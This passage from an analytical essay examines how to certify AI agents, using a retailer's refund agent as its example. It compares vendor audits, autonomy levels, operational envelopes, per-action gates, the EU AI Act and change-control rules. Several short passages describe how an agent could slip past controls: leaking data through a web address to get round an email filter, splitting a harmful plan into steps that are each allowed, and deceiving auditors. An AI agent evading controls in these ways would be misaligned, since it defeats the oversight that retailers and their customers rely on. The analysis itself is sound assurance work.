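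The combination makes sense for the retailer. Suppose AIUC's testers find that the agent never reveals another customer's address. That finding is of little use if forty of the vendor's engineers can change the agent's instructions without anyone noticing, and a SOC 2 report deals with this sort of access. A SOC 2 report alone would not be enough either, because the accountant would not try to persuade the agent to misbehave.

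The offering is less clearly "comprehensive". The vendor applies for it, so the examination would naturally cover only the vendor's side of the agent. The retailer's returns policy, its choice of refund limit and how closely its staff read transcripts are business risks too, and the retailer would have to arrange a separate assessment of those.

Accounting firms are preparing to sell the service. EisnerAmper, another accounting firm, announced in a notice carried by Targeted News Service that its partners had helped develop the certification. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor on 4 November. More auditors should make certificates cheaper and will give vendors more choice. Zeltser expects auditors to compete, as they did with earlier security certifications, before buyers learn what to ask.

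### Malta's certificates for a stated purpose

Systems were being certified for specific uses before today's agents existed. A Maltese law of 2018 allowed a new public body, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, to certify blockchain systems, and the authority extended the voluntary scheme to AI in 2019. The applicant described the system and its purpose in a document called a blueprint, and an independent systems auditor checked the actual system against it. The certificate applied only to that purpose, so a company whose program was certified for sorting job applications could not use the certificate to sell the same program for approving loans.

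The authority's guidelines for AI systems also called for a "harness", additional software that keeps the AI within set bounds whatever it outputs. The refund tool in the retailer's agent works the same way, rejecting any refund above $200. A harness makes certification much easier because the auditor can establish a few limits by inspecting ordinary code, and needs to test the AI only for what it might do within them.

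### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose to certify how independently an agent may work. They define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | How the retailer's refunds might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the claim and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent share the work and can take over from each other |
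| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the employee for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for certain decisions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the employee can watch or switch it off |

An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and its environment. An agent's level of autonomy is partly a design choice, since a developer can keep a very capable agent at level 2 by making it wait for people. A poor agent can also run at level 5, although it should not.

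To get the certificate, the developer gives an independent body an "autonomy case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below the requested level. Feng and colleagues take the idea from safety cases, which engineers write to show that a system such as a railway signal is acceptably safe for a given use. For the retailer's agent, the case might include the code that sends larger refund requests to staff and logs showing that staff received them. The developer has to renew the certificate if it later changes the agent or its environment in a way that could affect the level.

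Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring autonomy by how much help an agent needs, which they call assisted evaluation. The evaluator sets a target score on a set of tasks and finds the lowest level of user involvement at which the agent reaches it. Suppose the target is to decide 95% of refund claims correctly, and the agent gets 88% right alone, 93% when an employee approves the doubtful cases, and 97% when it can consult an employee throughout. It would be certified for level 3 and no higher, because it reaches the target only when it can consult the employee.

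The result depends on the helper as well as the agent. An evaluator's assistant with ten cases to check will probably catch more mistakes than a shop employee in the last hour of a shift, so the same agent could receive a higher level in the laboratory than it would in the shop.

The levels are also too coarse to replace a scope statement. The retailer's agent is at level 4 because it works alone until a refund exceeds $200, but an agent that stops only above $20,000 is also at level 4. It isn't obvious who the "user" is, either. The customer uses the agent too but can't approve anything, so the certificate would have to specify that "user" means the retailer's staff.

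The level could still be very useful as a heading on a certificate, because a buyer who sees "level 4" knows at once to ask which decisions go to a person.

### The operational envelope

The operational envelope in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, published in June 2026, gives the certifier something more exact to check. With a letter each for actions, subjects, safety properties, regulations and level of autonomy, the envelope is

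E = (A, S, P, R, L)

For the retailer's agent, A might contain "find an order", "send an email" and "refund up to $200". S would be customers with an order at the shop. P might contain the property that refunds never exceed what the customer paid. R would list consumer and data-protection law, and L would state that the agent acts alone up to the $200 limit.

A computer can check some of this. A run can be treated as a list of steps, each with an action and a subject. The run is within the first three parts of the envelope if every action is in A, every subject is in S, and the run as a whole satisfies every property in P. A computer can apply this test to thousands of recorded conversations, provided someone has written the properties precisely enough. Compliance with R is harder to check, because a judge may have to decide whether a refusal was fair under consumer law.

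Writing the envelope down exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in ordinary language. If a customer gets six refunds of $190 on a single $300 order, each refund is within the limit in A. The property in P catches the problem if all six happen in one conversation. If each happens in a separate conversation, every run may look fine, because safety properties that apply to one run at a time don't cover the total across runs. The retailer needs a rule that covers the order's whole history, and the payment system is the natural place to enforce it.

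An envelope also cannot cover everything the retailer cares about. When the agent refunds $150 to someone who lied about a broken parcel, the action, the subject and the amount are all permitted. The certificate would need a separate statement about how often this happens, supported by test results. That statement requires different evidence from a claim that refunds never exceed $200.

### Certificates for a single task

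A certificate could be narrower still and cover one task. This might suit agents that work for the customer instead of the retailer. Suppose a customer's agent logs in to the customer's account to return a kettle. With the customer's password, it could also change the delivery address, read ten years of orders or buy a television. The retailer might want to admit agents certified for returning goods but not let them do anything else.

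Certifying an agent for a single task, such as returning an item, is easier because the right outcome is fairly clear. The agent should return the correct item from the correct account and change nothing else, which testers can check by comparing the account before and after. But the certificate would protect the shopper only if the retailer's website also restricted the agent to that task. Otherwise, an agent that handles returns flawlessly could still order a television if given other instructions. A shopper would also need many certificates to cover an ordinary week's tasks, which probably limits the approach to a few risky ones, such as payments and changes of address.

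### A scope statement for the retailer's agent

All of these designs depend on describing the agent precisely. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended that reports of AI failures record the affected deployment configuration and the providers it depended on. If certificates recorded the same details, an investigator could tell whether the agent that failed was the one that had been certified.

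A good scope statement for the retailer's agent might read as follows, with invented details:

| Item | Scope |
|---|---|
| Agent | Returns Assistant 3.2, in the retailer's configuration of 2 November 2026 |
| Model | The AI company's model, identified by its exact version |
| Tasks | Answering questions about orders; deciding refund claims for lost, damaged or unwanted goods |
| Users | US customers writing in English through the website's chat |
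| Goods | Household goods priced at up to $400 |
| Instructions | Returns policy of 1 October 2026, as converted into steps by the retailer |
| Tools | Order search, email and refund functions, each identified by version |
| Permissions | Read access to orders; refunds of up to $200 in total per order, enforced in the refund tool's code |
| Memory | The current conversation and notes from the same customer's earlier ones |
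| Filters | Incoming and outgoing filters on, at the vendor's standard settings |
| Human oversight | Staff approve larger refunds, enforced in the payment system, and read 2% of transcripts each week |
| Testing | 1,200 trial conversations on 5–9 November 2026, 400 of them with unjustified claims, using a copy of the payment system |
| Criteria | AIUC-1, fourth-quarter 2026 version, plus the retailer's limit on unjustified refunds |
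| Not covered | Phone calls, other languages, business customers, and decisions by staff after a handover |
| Validity | 16 November 2026 to 15 November 2027, subject to quarterly retests |

The vendor could not write this alone, because the retailer sets the policy, the limit and the oversight. Separate certificates for each shop would also be expensive for a vendor with 500 client shops. The vendor might instead certify a range of configurations, such as any refund limit up to $200 that the code enforces, and have the assessor test the most permissive settings. Each shop would then have to confirm that its settings are within the range.

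Suppose the certificate gives the scope simply as "the support agent". That description would fit at least three agents: the vendor's demonstration version, with twenty invented orders and no connection to a payment system; the agent in the table; and a version for business customers, with a $5,000 limit that exists only in the instructions. The certificate would look the same for all three, even if the vendor were honest.

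If the testers used the demonstration version, the agent had no way to pay refunds, so it could not have paid a wrong one in any trial conversation and might have earned a perfect score. The retailer could find this out by asking the vendor whether the refund tool was connected during the tests, but the description "the support agent" gives it no reason to ask.

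## Whether to certify the organisation, the agent or each action

The retailer could ask for a certificate about its vendor or a certificate about the agent. It could also leave the agent uncertified and have software check every refund before any money leaves. The argument for certifying the agent has four premises:

1. Harm comes from what the deployed agent does.
2. An organisation can follow sound policies and still run an agent that misbehaves.
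3. An assessor can measure the agent's behaviour at a bearable cost.
4. The agent stays the same long enough for the result to matter.

Therefore, a certificate should cover the agent.

This argument implies that certifying vendors isn't enough, though it may still be useful. If measuring an agent's behaviour were too expensive, or agents changed too fast for the results to mean anything, a certificate about the vendor might be the best the retailer could get.

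### Where the harm comes from

For refunds the first premise is nearly obvious, since the retailer loses money when its agent pays the wrong person. It is less obvious for the AI company that makes the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. Thieves could copy its weights (the numbers that training produces) and run it without the developer's filters. The developer's staff may also use internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The vendor has similar risks on a smaller scale. For example, one of its engineers could copy the order database, and trial conversations with the agent would not reveal it.

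These harms are a reason to review the vendor's security as well as test the agent, but they hardly affect the case for testing whether the agent gives unjustified refunds. They matter more to a regulator, who has to worry about everything an AI company does and would miss a lot by looking only at released products.

### Whether sound policies are enough

A defender of management-system certificates could say that if the agent keeps paying people who lie for months and nobody fixes it, the vendor's policies were not sound. A-LIGN's *AI Agents Are Running in Your Business* makes a similar case. A-LIGN, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, wants companies to list everything each agent can access, review important changes before release, measure normal behaviour and plan how to suspend an agent. It links this advice to clauses of the standard. It also recommends enforcing refund limits in the connected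 system instead of in the agent's instructions. A vendor that did all this would probably have a decent agent.

But if policies count as sound only when they produce good agents, someone has to examine the agents to judge the policies. The standards also leave the vendor a lot of freedom. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) observes that governance standards clarify what a company should monitor and improve, but not where its software should check an approval threshold or how it should block an unsafe tool call. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI systems, treats certifying a company's management system and reviewing whether one system keeps to its mandate as separate engagements.

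It is easy to imagine a careful vendor with a bad agent. Suppose an engineer adds the instruction that customers must send a photo of any damage, a second engineer approves it, and both record the change properly. In use, the agent accepts a customer's statement that the photo is on its way. Everyone followed the policy, and the agent still pays people it shouldn't. (The PIP fraud was a different problem, because PIP did not follow the process that its certifier had approved.)

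### What it costs to assess an agent

Chan and colleagues warn that some properties of agents may be impossible or extremely difficult to verify. They doubt, for example, that anyone can put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. Rare failures also take many trials to find. A certificate can still state something narrower, such as that the agent paid 3% of the false claims in a set of tests. An assessor can also confirm some hard limits just by reading code.

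Whether an assessment is worth its cost depends on how many buyers share it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer's agent handles 20,000 claims a year and wrongly pays 3% of them, at an average of $60. The retailer then loses $36,000 a year on 600 wrong payments. If a $50,000 assessment leads to fixes that halve the losses, the retailer saves $18,000 a year, which is a poor return for one shop. If the vendor supplies 500 such shops, their combined saving is $9 million a year, provided the evidence holds for all of them.

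Certifying organisations isn't obviously easier than certifying AI systems. Cihon and colleagues rated both kinds of third-party certification "medium" for feasibility. An AI system is fairly well defined, but assessors have little experience with assessing one. Company audits have a long history but need new methods for AI. Cihon and colleagues also rated both kinds "high" for accuracy in their summary table, but rated system certification only "medium" in the text. These judgements date from 2021 and are based on seven programmes and proposals, so they can't establish which kind is easier for today's agents.

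### Agents that change, and failures nobody foresaw

Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as companies adjust their models and the software around them. Cihon and colleagues recommend that certification programmes emphasise human and institutional criteria, such as ethics training for developers, because these stay useful as technology changes, while technical criteria need regular updating. Companies, executives and citizens will probably still be involved in AI when today's test methods are obsolete.

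They also argue that AI will bring challenges nobody can foresee, so a programme should make it more likely that whoever faces them will act well. Suppose fraudsters discover that the retailer's agent accepts AI-generated photos of cracked kettles, a trick that none of the trial conversations included. The retailer's losses then depend on whether the vendor notices the rise in claims, who has the authority to stop the agent, and how quickly somebody fixes it. These are facts about the organisation that even recent tests of the agent would not reveal.

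This is probably the best argument for certifying organisations. Certifying the agent more often only partly answers it. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to audit findings, so that a finding lapses automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true. The retailer would then know that a test result no longer applies if the vendor installs a different version of the model. A limit in the refund tool's code can also still apply when the model changes. Neither measure helps against a kind of fraud that no tester thought of.

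But organisations change too. A week after the audit, the vendor could dismiss the team that reads complaints, and the retailer would see no new version number to signal the change. Criteria about people can also go out of date. Cihon and colleagues give certificates for individuals low ratings, partly because knowledge of AI methods dates quickly. Other criteria last for years but have little to do with refunds. If every developer took an ethics course in 2024, that will still be true in 2030, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent pays refunds to customers who lie.

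### Auditing whole AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine whole AI companies, with deep access to confidential information. The proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. Its main aim in covering the whole company is to avoid what they call abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart at the retailer's vendor.

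An auditor may examine the best-behaved product and miss a riskier one, such as a business version whose $5,000 limit exists only in its instructions. The settings in use may differ from those audited, for instance because the vendor has loosened a filter for a fifth of its users. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. If one agent can refund up to $200, another can issue vouchers for up to $200, and neither checks what the other has done, a customer can be compensated twice for the same kettle. The public product may also be well protected while the systems behind it are not. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

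Their auditors would therefore look at models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for some of its computing power may be using a large, unannounced model internally. Governance matters partly because it helps auditors judge the other evidence. For example, knowing who wrote a safety document and what that person stood to gain helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

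The proposal includes four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Typical length | What auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Test a particular system, with limited access to confidential information |
| 2 | Months at least | Examine one or more systems and company practices, interview staff, and repeat some of the company's own tests |
| 3 | Several years | Monitor continuously, with full access to the models and authority to examine any area of concern |
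| 4 | Continuous | Look for active attempts to deceive them, with a full understanding of systems, hardware and governance |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

So the proposal is less opposed to certifying agents than it first appears. Level 1, which the proposal describes as the peak of current practice, is an audit of one particular system, and auditors at the higher levels would still test systems. AIUC's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, is one of the listed contributors.

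Brundage and colleagues go further and call the company the best level of analysis for forming confident conclusions. That may be right for conclusions about the company, but the retailer wants a conclusion about one agent. A favourable finding about the whole company could mislead the retailer, just as one about a single product could mislead a regulator. The retailer's vendor is also not a frontier developer, and an audit lasting months might cost the vendor more than it earns from the agent.

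### Agents that users run themselves

Company audits also depend on a company controlling the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest, as an example, that an auditor could verify that a cloud provider runs only agents that have passed certain safety standards. They add that certifying companies may achieve little if many people alter agents and run them on their own. For example, a shopper might download an open model, give it the password to a shop account and add instructions from a web forum on getting the largest possible refund. Even if the model's developer held every available certificate, the retailer would learn almost nothing from them about the shopper's agent.

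Certifying the agent is also difficult here, because the shopper has little reason to apply for a certificate and could change the agent after getting one. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. But a retailer that turned away every uncertified agent might lose honest customers. It may do better to check each request, regardless of who or what sent it.

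### Checking each action

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes to do this for all high-stakes actions. Institutions already treat people this way. Before a patient gets a controlled drug, independent sources have to confirm the patient's record, the check for drug interactions and the doctor's licence, but nobody inspects the doctor's reasoning. Under the proposal, an agent may plan as it likes but has no power to carry out certain actions itself. For a $45 refund, it would work like this:

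1. The agent declares that it wants to refund $45 on a particular order. A control service gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements from independent sources. The order system might confirm that the customer paid $60 for the kettle, the courier that it delivered the parcel, and the payment system that the customer has had no earlier refund. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time.
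3. The control service checks that the signatures are genuine, that every statement belongs to this request, that none has expired and that none is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the facts and refuses the refund unless the rule allows it.
4. If the rule allows the refund, the service makes the payment or gives the agent a permission that works only for that payment. It records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

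The agent can't forge the evidence because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys, and it can't reuse last week's statements because they contain a different identifier. The retailer doesn't need to know which model the agent uses.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* uses mathematics to show that an action satisfies a rule. It translates the rule into a calculation whose result is zero if the rule holds and positive if it doesn't. The statement a = b becomes (a − b)². A limit becomes 0 if the amount is within it and 1 if not. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the rule is that the order number in the request matches the shop's records and that the refund is at most $200. A $45 refund on order 5021 gives

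(5021 − 5021)² + 0 = 0

and satisfies the rule. A $250 refund on the same order gives 0 + 1 = 1 and fails. The two parts can't cancel out, because neither is ever negative. The agent then attaches a short cryptographic proof that the result is zero. The payment system can check this proof without trusting the agent or repeating the calculation, and in some versions without seeing the customer's private data.

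A third approach is to build the permissions into the system so that the agent cannot get around them. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what its controls cover. In one example, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data, but the agent can put the same data into a web address and open it with its browsing tool. Controls can also cover things the agent is unable to do, such as a search for card numbers in the emails of an agent with no access to card data. A vendor could list many such controls without gaining any protection from them.

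McCann proposes that the agent's program should only submit requests, and that a single gate should carry out or refuse each one. He supports this with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour will comply with a given policy. The gate avoids this problem because it checks only the request, for example whether the agent has permission to pay refunds. Despite the theorem, an assessor can still test one agent and estimate how often it makes mistakes. McCann accepts that several imperfect safeguards together can make a system safe enough for many uses.

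| Approach | What it guarantees about a refund | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attested preconditions | The named sources confirmed the required facts for this refund before the statements expired | That the sources are honest and correct |
| Proof-carrying actions | The refund satisfies the formal rule, given the data in the proof | That the data match what really happened |
| Enforced permissions | The refund went through the gate and met its conditions | That no other route leads to the payment system |

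### Why perfect enforcement can still fail

None of these guarantees shows that the rule is a good one. McCann writes that a system of this kind with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy", and the other two proposals contain similar warnings. The gate checks each request only against the rule as written, not against its purpose. If someone types a limit of $2,000 instead of $200, the gate will apply the wrong limit to every request while working as designed. If the rule allows refunds of up to $200 whenever the customer reports damage, a false report will satisfy it as well as a true one.

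A gate also can't catch harm that the agent causes without requesting an action. If the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer's claim, no payment request reaches the gate. The agent could turn down every claim from one part of town without breaking a rule about payments. It could also harm customers through wrong advice, for example by telling them they have no right to return a faulty kettle, and this wouldn't involve the payment system either.

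Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. He also expects the checks to take too much time and effort for many routine actions. The retailer might reasonably require three signed statements for a $900 phone but not for a $45 kettle.

Someone also has to confirm that the gate covers every route to the payment system and that its rules make sense. A certificate could cover this, and it would be easier to get right than one for the whole agent, because the gate is ordinary software with a narrow job. Checking actions works well for limits that the retailer can state exactly, but much less well for decisions that need judgement, such as whether a customer is telling the truth.

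### The EU AI Act

Some schemes examine both the system and the organisation. In 2018 Australia's chief scientist, Alan Finkel, proposed a "Turing Certification" for AI developers and their low-risk products. Cihon and colleagues thought this combination could be especially effective, but by 2021 nobody had put it into practice. The EU AI Act requires a similar combination for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

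Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which its provider has to state. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but software that the same vendor sold for screening job applicants would be, because employment is one of the areas the Act lists. A-LIGN gives the example of an agent that summarises meeting notes. Few obligations apply until somebody connects it to a hiring system, and then many more do, although the agent is built in the same way.

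Before selling the hiring software, the vendor must establish that the software meets requirements for its stated purpose on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, among others. The vendor must also have a quality management system, with procedures for design, testing, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. If the vendor later makes a substantial modification to the software, it must assess the software again.

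For most stand-alone systems, including hiring software, the provider does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. The AI Act calls this conformity assessment, but in the NIST guide's terms it is a supplier's declaration, not certification. An outside notified body must assess some biometric systems and many products that contain AI, such as medical devices. Where the Act's own procedure applies, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, and it can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

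*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 does not govern whether a specific system may go on the market, so a certificate under that standard is not enough on its own. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) likewise finds that the certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the Act. The paper contrasts the standard with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire for assessing a single system step by step. A vendor assessing its own hiring software would probably find the questionnaire more helpful.

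These duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of how well the combined assessment works. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) puts the date for AI in regulated products at 2 August 2028 and says the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish standards on how to comply.

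### The UN rules on automated driving

A driverless car has some of the same problems as a refund agent, with much more at stake. It acts without approval for each step, it meets situations that nobody tested, and its manufacturer changes the software after sale. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human.

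Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a draft that requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, subject to audit, covering development, production and use. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case for the driving system and show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must report significant incidents, and each car must record data relevant to safety.

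The audit examines the manufacturer's organisation as well as documents about a particular car. According to draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the authority checks that the manufacturer's safety policy covers its organisational structure, evidence of its commitment to safety and how it engages staff in a culture of safety. The assessment of the car can include confirmatory tests in addition to the manufacturer's own.

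According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. This is probably sensible, since no list of test manoeuvres could represent all traffic and manufacturers could tune their cars to any list. But the authority must then judge an argument, which takes more expertise than reading a score. The safety case also gives the authority evidence about the particular driving system, whereas the FDA's pilot did not show how well an appraisal of a company predicts the safety of its products.

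Vehicle regulators have combined the two kinds of assessment. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on cyber security, has separate sections on approving the vehicle and on certifying the manufacturer's cyber security management system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which set rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, refers in its preamble to a safety management system as well as to traffic scenarios, simulation results and data from cars in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal by Germany and the UK to amend an older regulation so that manufacturers would have to show at least every three years that their safety management still complies.

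An approval under the new rules won't count everywhere. The forum added the same rules to two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer can sell a car produced in one member country in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision. Each country in the 1998 agreement uses its own process to adopt all or part of the rules, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. A forum official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to the same CTV News article.

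*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, points out that a car's technical ability to drive does not ensure that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely. Similarly, the agent's technical ability does not ensure that the retailer's staff will know how to take over a difficult refund from it.

### Which premises each approach accepts

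All of these approaches accept that an organisation with sound policies can still run a bad system. They disagree more about the other premises:

| Approach | Harm comes from what the deployed agent does | Assessors can measure behaviour at a bearable cost | The agent stays the same long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide audits | Only in part, because theft and internal use also cause harm | Yes for a basic audit, but the deepest audits are not yet feasible | No, so auditors should also monitor continuously |
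| Checks on each action | Yes, through its consequential actions | Not needed | Not needed |
| EU AI Act | Yes, depending on the system's purpose | Yes, with most providers assessing their own systems | Yes, until a substantial modification |
| UN driving rules | Yes | Only in part, so a safety case supplements tests | Only in part, so manufacturers monitor cars in use |

Certifying only the management system makes most sense if you doubt that assessors can measure agents affordably, or that agents stay the same for long enough. These doubts are reasonable for an agent that changes every week. They are much weaker for the retailer's agent if the vendor fixes its version and settings for a few months at a time.

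The retailer should probably ask for a certificate that covers the agent and includes a few requirements for the vendor. The payment system can enforce exact limits, but decisions that need judgement have to be tested. The vendor requirements can then cover only what those tests leave out, mainly who may change the agent and how the vendor responds to a new kind of failure.

An assessor could measure that response. With the retailer's consent, it could send a new type of false claim through the live agent twenty times a day and record how long the vendor takes to notice, stop the payments and fix the agent. If the vendor needs two days, the retailer loses a few thousand dollars to the next real fraud of this kind. If nobody has noticed after a month, the vendor's incident-handling policy offers little protection, even if an auditor has approved it.

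## When a changed agent is still the certified agent

The retailer's certificate describes the agent as it was configured on 2 November 2026. By February the retailer will probably be running a slightly different version, and someone will have to decide whether the certificate still applies.

Comparing the parts of the two versions is too strict a test, because correcting a spelling mistake in the apology email would make the agent a new one. Comparing behaviour is closer to what the retailer cares about, but an agent can behave differently between runs even when nothing has changed, and nobody can compare two versions on every possible conversation.

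It's more useful to ask whether the evidence behind each statement in the certificate still supports it. The statement that refunds never exceed $200 per order depends on the refund tool's code, so it still holds if the model is replaced. The statement that the agent pays at most 3% of false claims depends on trial conversations, and almost any change to the agent could undermine it. The changed agent may therefore still count as the certified agent for the refund limit but not for the false-claim rate.

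### Four changes to the retailer's agent

Suppose the AI company updates its model. The certificate names an exact version, but the vendor's software requests the model by a general name that always points to the newest version. The update therefore takes effect overnight without any action by the vendor or the retailer, and the new model is more inclined to believe customers when the facts are unclear.

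Next, the retailer changes one line of the instructions from "Ask for a photo of the damage" to "Ask for a photo of the damage if the customer can easily take one." This helps both honest and dishonest customers.

Then the vendor connects a tool that issues store credit, for customers who don't want to wait for a refund. The $200 limit is in the refund tool's code, so it doesn't apply to store credit.

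The last change happens without anyone editing the agent. After three months the agent has notes on thousands of customers, whereas the customers in the trial conversations had little or no history. One note reads "told on 3 December that no photo is needed", so the agent now accepts this customer's claims without a photo. A dishonest customer could get the agent to write such a note.

### Evidence that hosted AI products change

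The supplier of a hosted model runs it on its own servers and can change it at any time. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which the ten leading chatbots returned false claims to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Anyone still relying on the 2024 figure would have expected about half the actual rate of false claims.

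This doesn't measure the products alone, because the news changes too, and the false stories of 2025 may have been harder to recognise. Newer models can also behave better, as they did in the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, so an old certificate may understate how well the updated agent behaves.

Testers can also check whether a user's history changes the answers. For *AI and Elections*, the American election group States United collected 402 responses to voters' questions from ChatGPT and Google AI in January and February 2026. It questioned Google AI both in incognito mode and through an account with a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections. The retailer's assessor could similarly run some trial conversations with customers who already have three months of notes.

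None of these figures measures how one model update affects an agent that pays refunds. They are a reason to expect some change within a year, but the retailer can't use them to estimate how large it will be.

### Three rules for deciding which changes count

Under a strict rule, any change to the agent voids its certificate. Applying it takes no judgement, since a computer can detect that a file has changed. But a vendor that finds a security hole would have to choose between fixing it and keeping its certificate.

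A change-plan rule allows changes that the vendor described in advance. The FDA uses one for medical devices that contain AI. It finalised its guidance on "predetermined change control plans" in December 2024, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the agency authorises the changes as part of the first marketing application. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan contain three things:

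1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. The methods for developing, validating and implementing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change the plan describes. The agency's ordinary rules still apply to any other change.

A plan for the retailer's agent might let the vendor switch to a newer model from the same AI company. The vendor would first have to repeat the 1,200 trial conversations, and could switch only if the agent paid no more than 12 of the 400 unjustified claims. The vendor would then use the new model for 5% of customers for a week before switching the rest. The impact assessment might also cover the risk that a stricter model could refuse honest claims, and set a limit on those refusals.

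A material-effect rule counts only changes that matter. The EU AI Act's version concerns "substantial modification" of a high-risk AI system that is already on the market or in use. As CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sets out, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it has at least one of two results:

- It affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
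- It modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under *Article 43* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, the system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same user. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider and take on the duties. But CERRE, a Brussels research centre, points out that the Commission's guide to EU product rules does not require new tests for aspects that the change does not affect.

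The EU test is also partly a change-plan rule, because a change that the provider planned for in the initial assessment isn't substantial. The Act applies this explicitly to systems that continue to learn in use. The European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes in how such a system works if the provider determined them beforehand and assessed them at the start.

Neither law is likely to cover the refund agent, which isn't a medical device and probably isn't high-risk. A private certifier could still use either law's test. CERRE warns that the EU test fits poorly where no initial conformity assessment exists, because there is nothing to compare the changed system with. The retailer's certificate would provide that baseline if it recorded the scope and the test results in enough detail.

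### The three rules applied to the four changes

| Change | Strict rule | Change-plan rule | Material-effect rule, as in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model under the old name | Void, if anyone notices | Allowed if the plan covers model updates and the vendor has run the required tests | Void if nobody planned for it and it affects a requirement |
| Edited line about photos | Void | Allowed only if the plan covers changes to what customers must show | Void if the agent now pays too many false claims |
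| Store-credit tool | Void | Void unless the plan describes the tool | Probably void, because the agent can pay customers in a way that nobody assessed |
| Three months of notes | Void after the first new note, or unaffected if the certificate ignores the notes' contents | Allowed within limits set by the plan, such as deleting notes after 90 days | Allowed if the vendor assessed the build-up at the start; otherwise it depends on the effect |

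The strict rule is unworkable for memory, because the agent may write a note in nearly every conversation and could lose its certificate after the first one. A certifier could instead require only that the memory mechanism stay the same, whatever the memory contains, but then the note about photos would not void the certificate.

The change-plan rule is hard to apply to the model update because the vendor neither planned it nor knew about it. The rule works only if the vendor's software requests an exact version of the model and the vendor decides when to switch.

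CERRE discusses a similar update under the EU rule, in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its hiring software with a newer version and the software's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether such updates were anticipated in the initial assessment. CERRE also lists new tools and revised system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) among the changes that may affect compliance, but it doesn't treat every such change as substantial.

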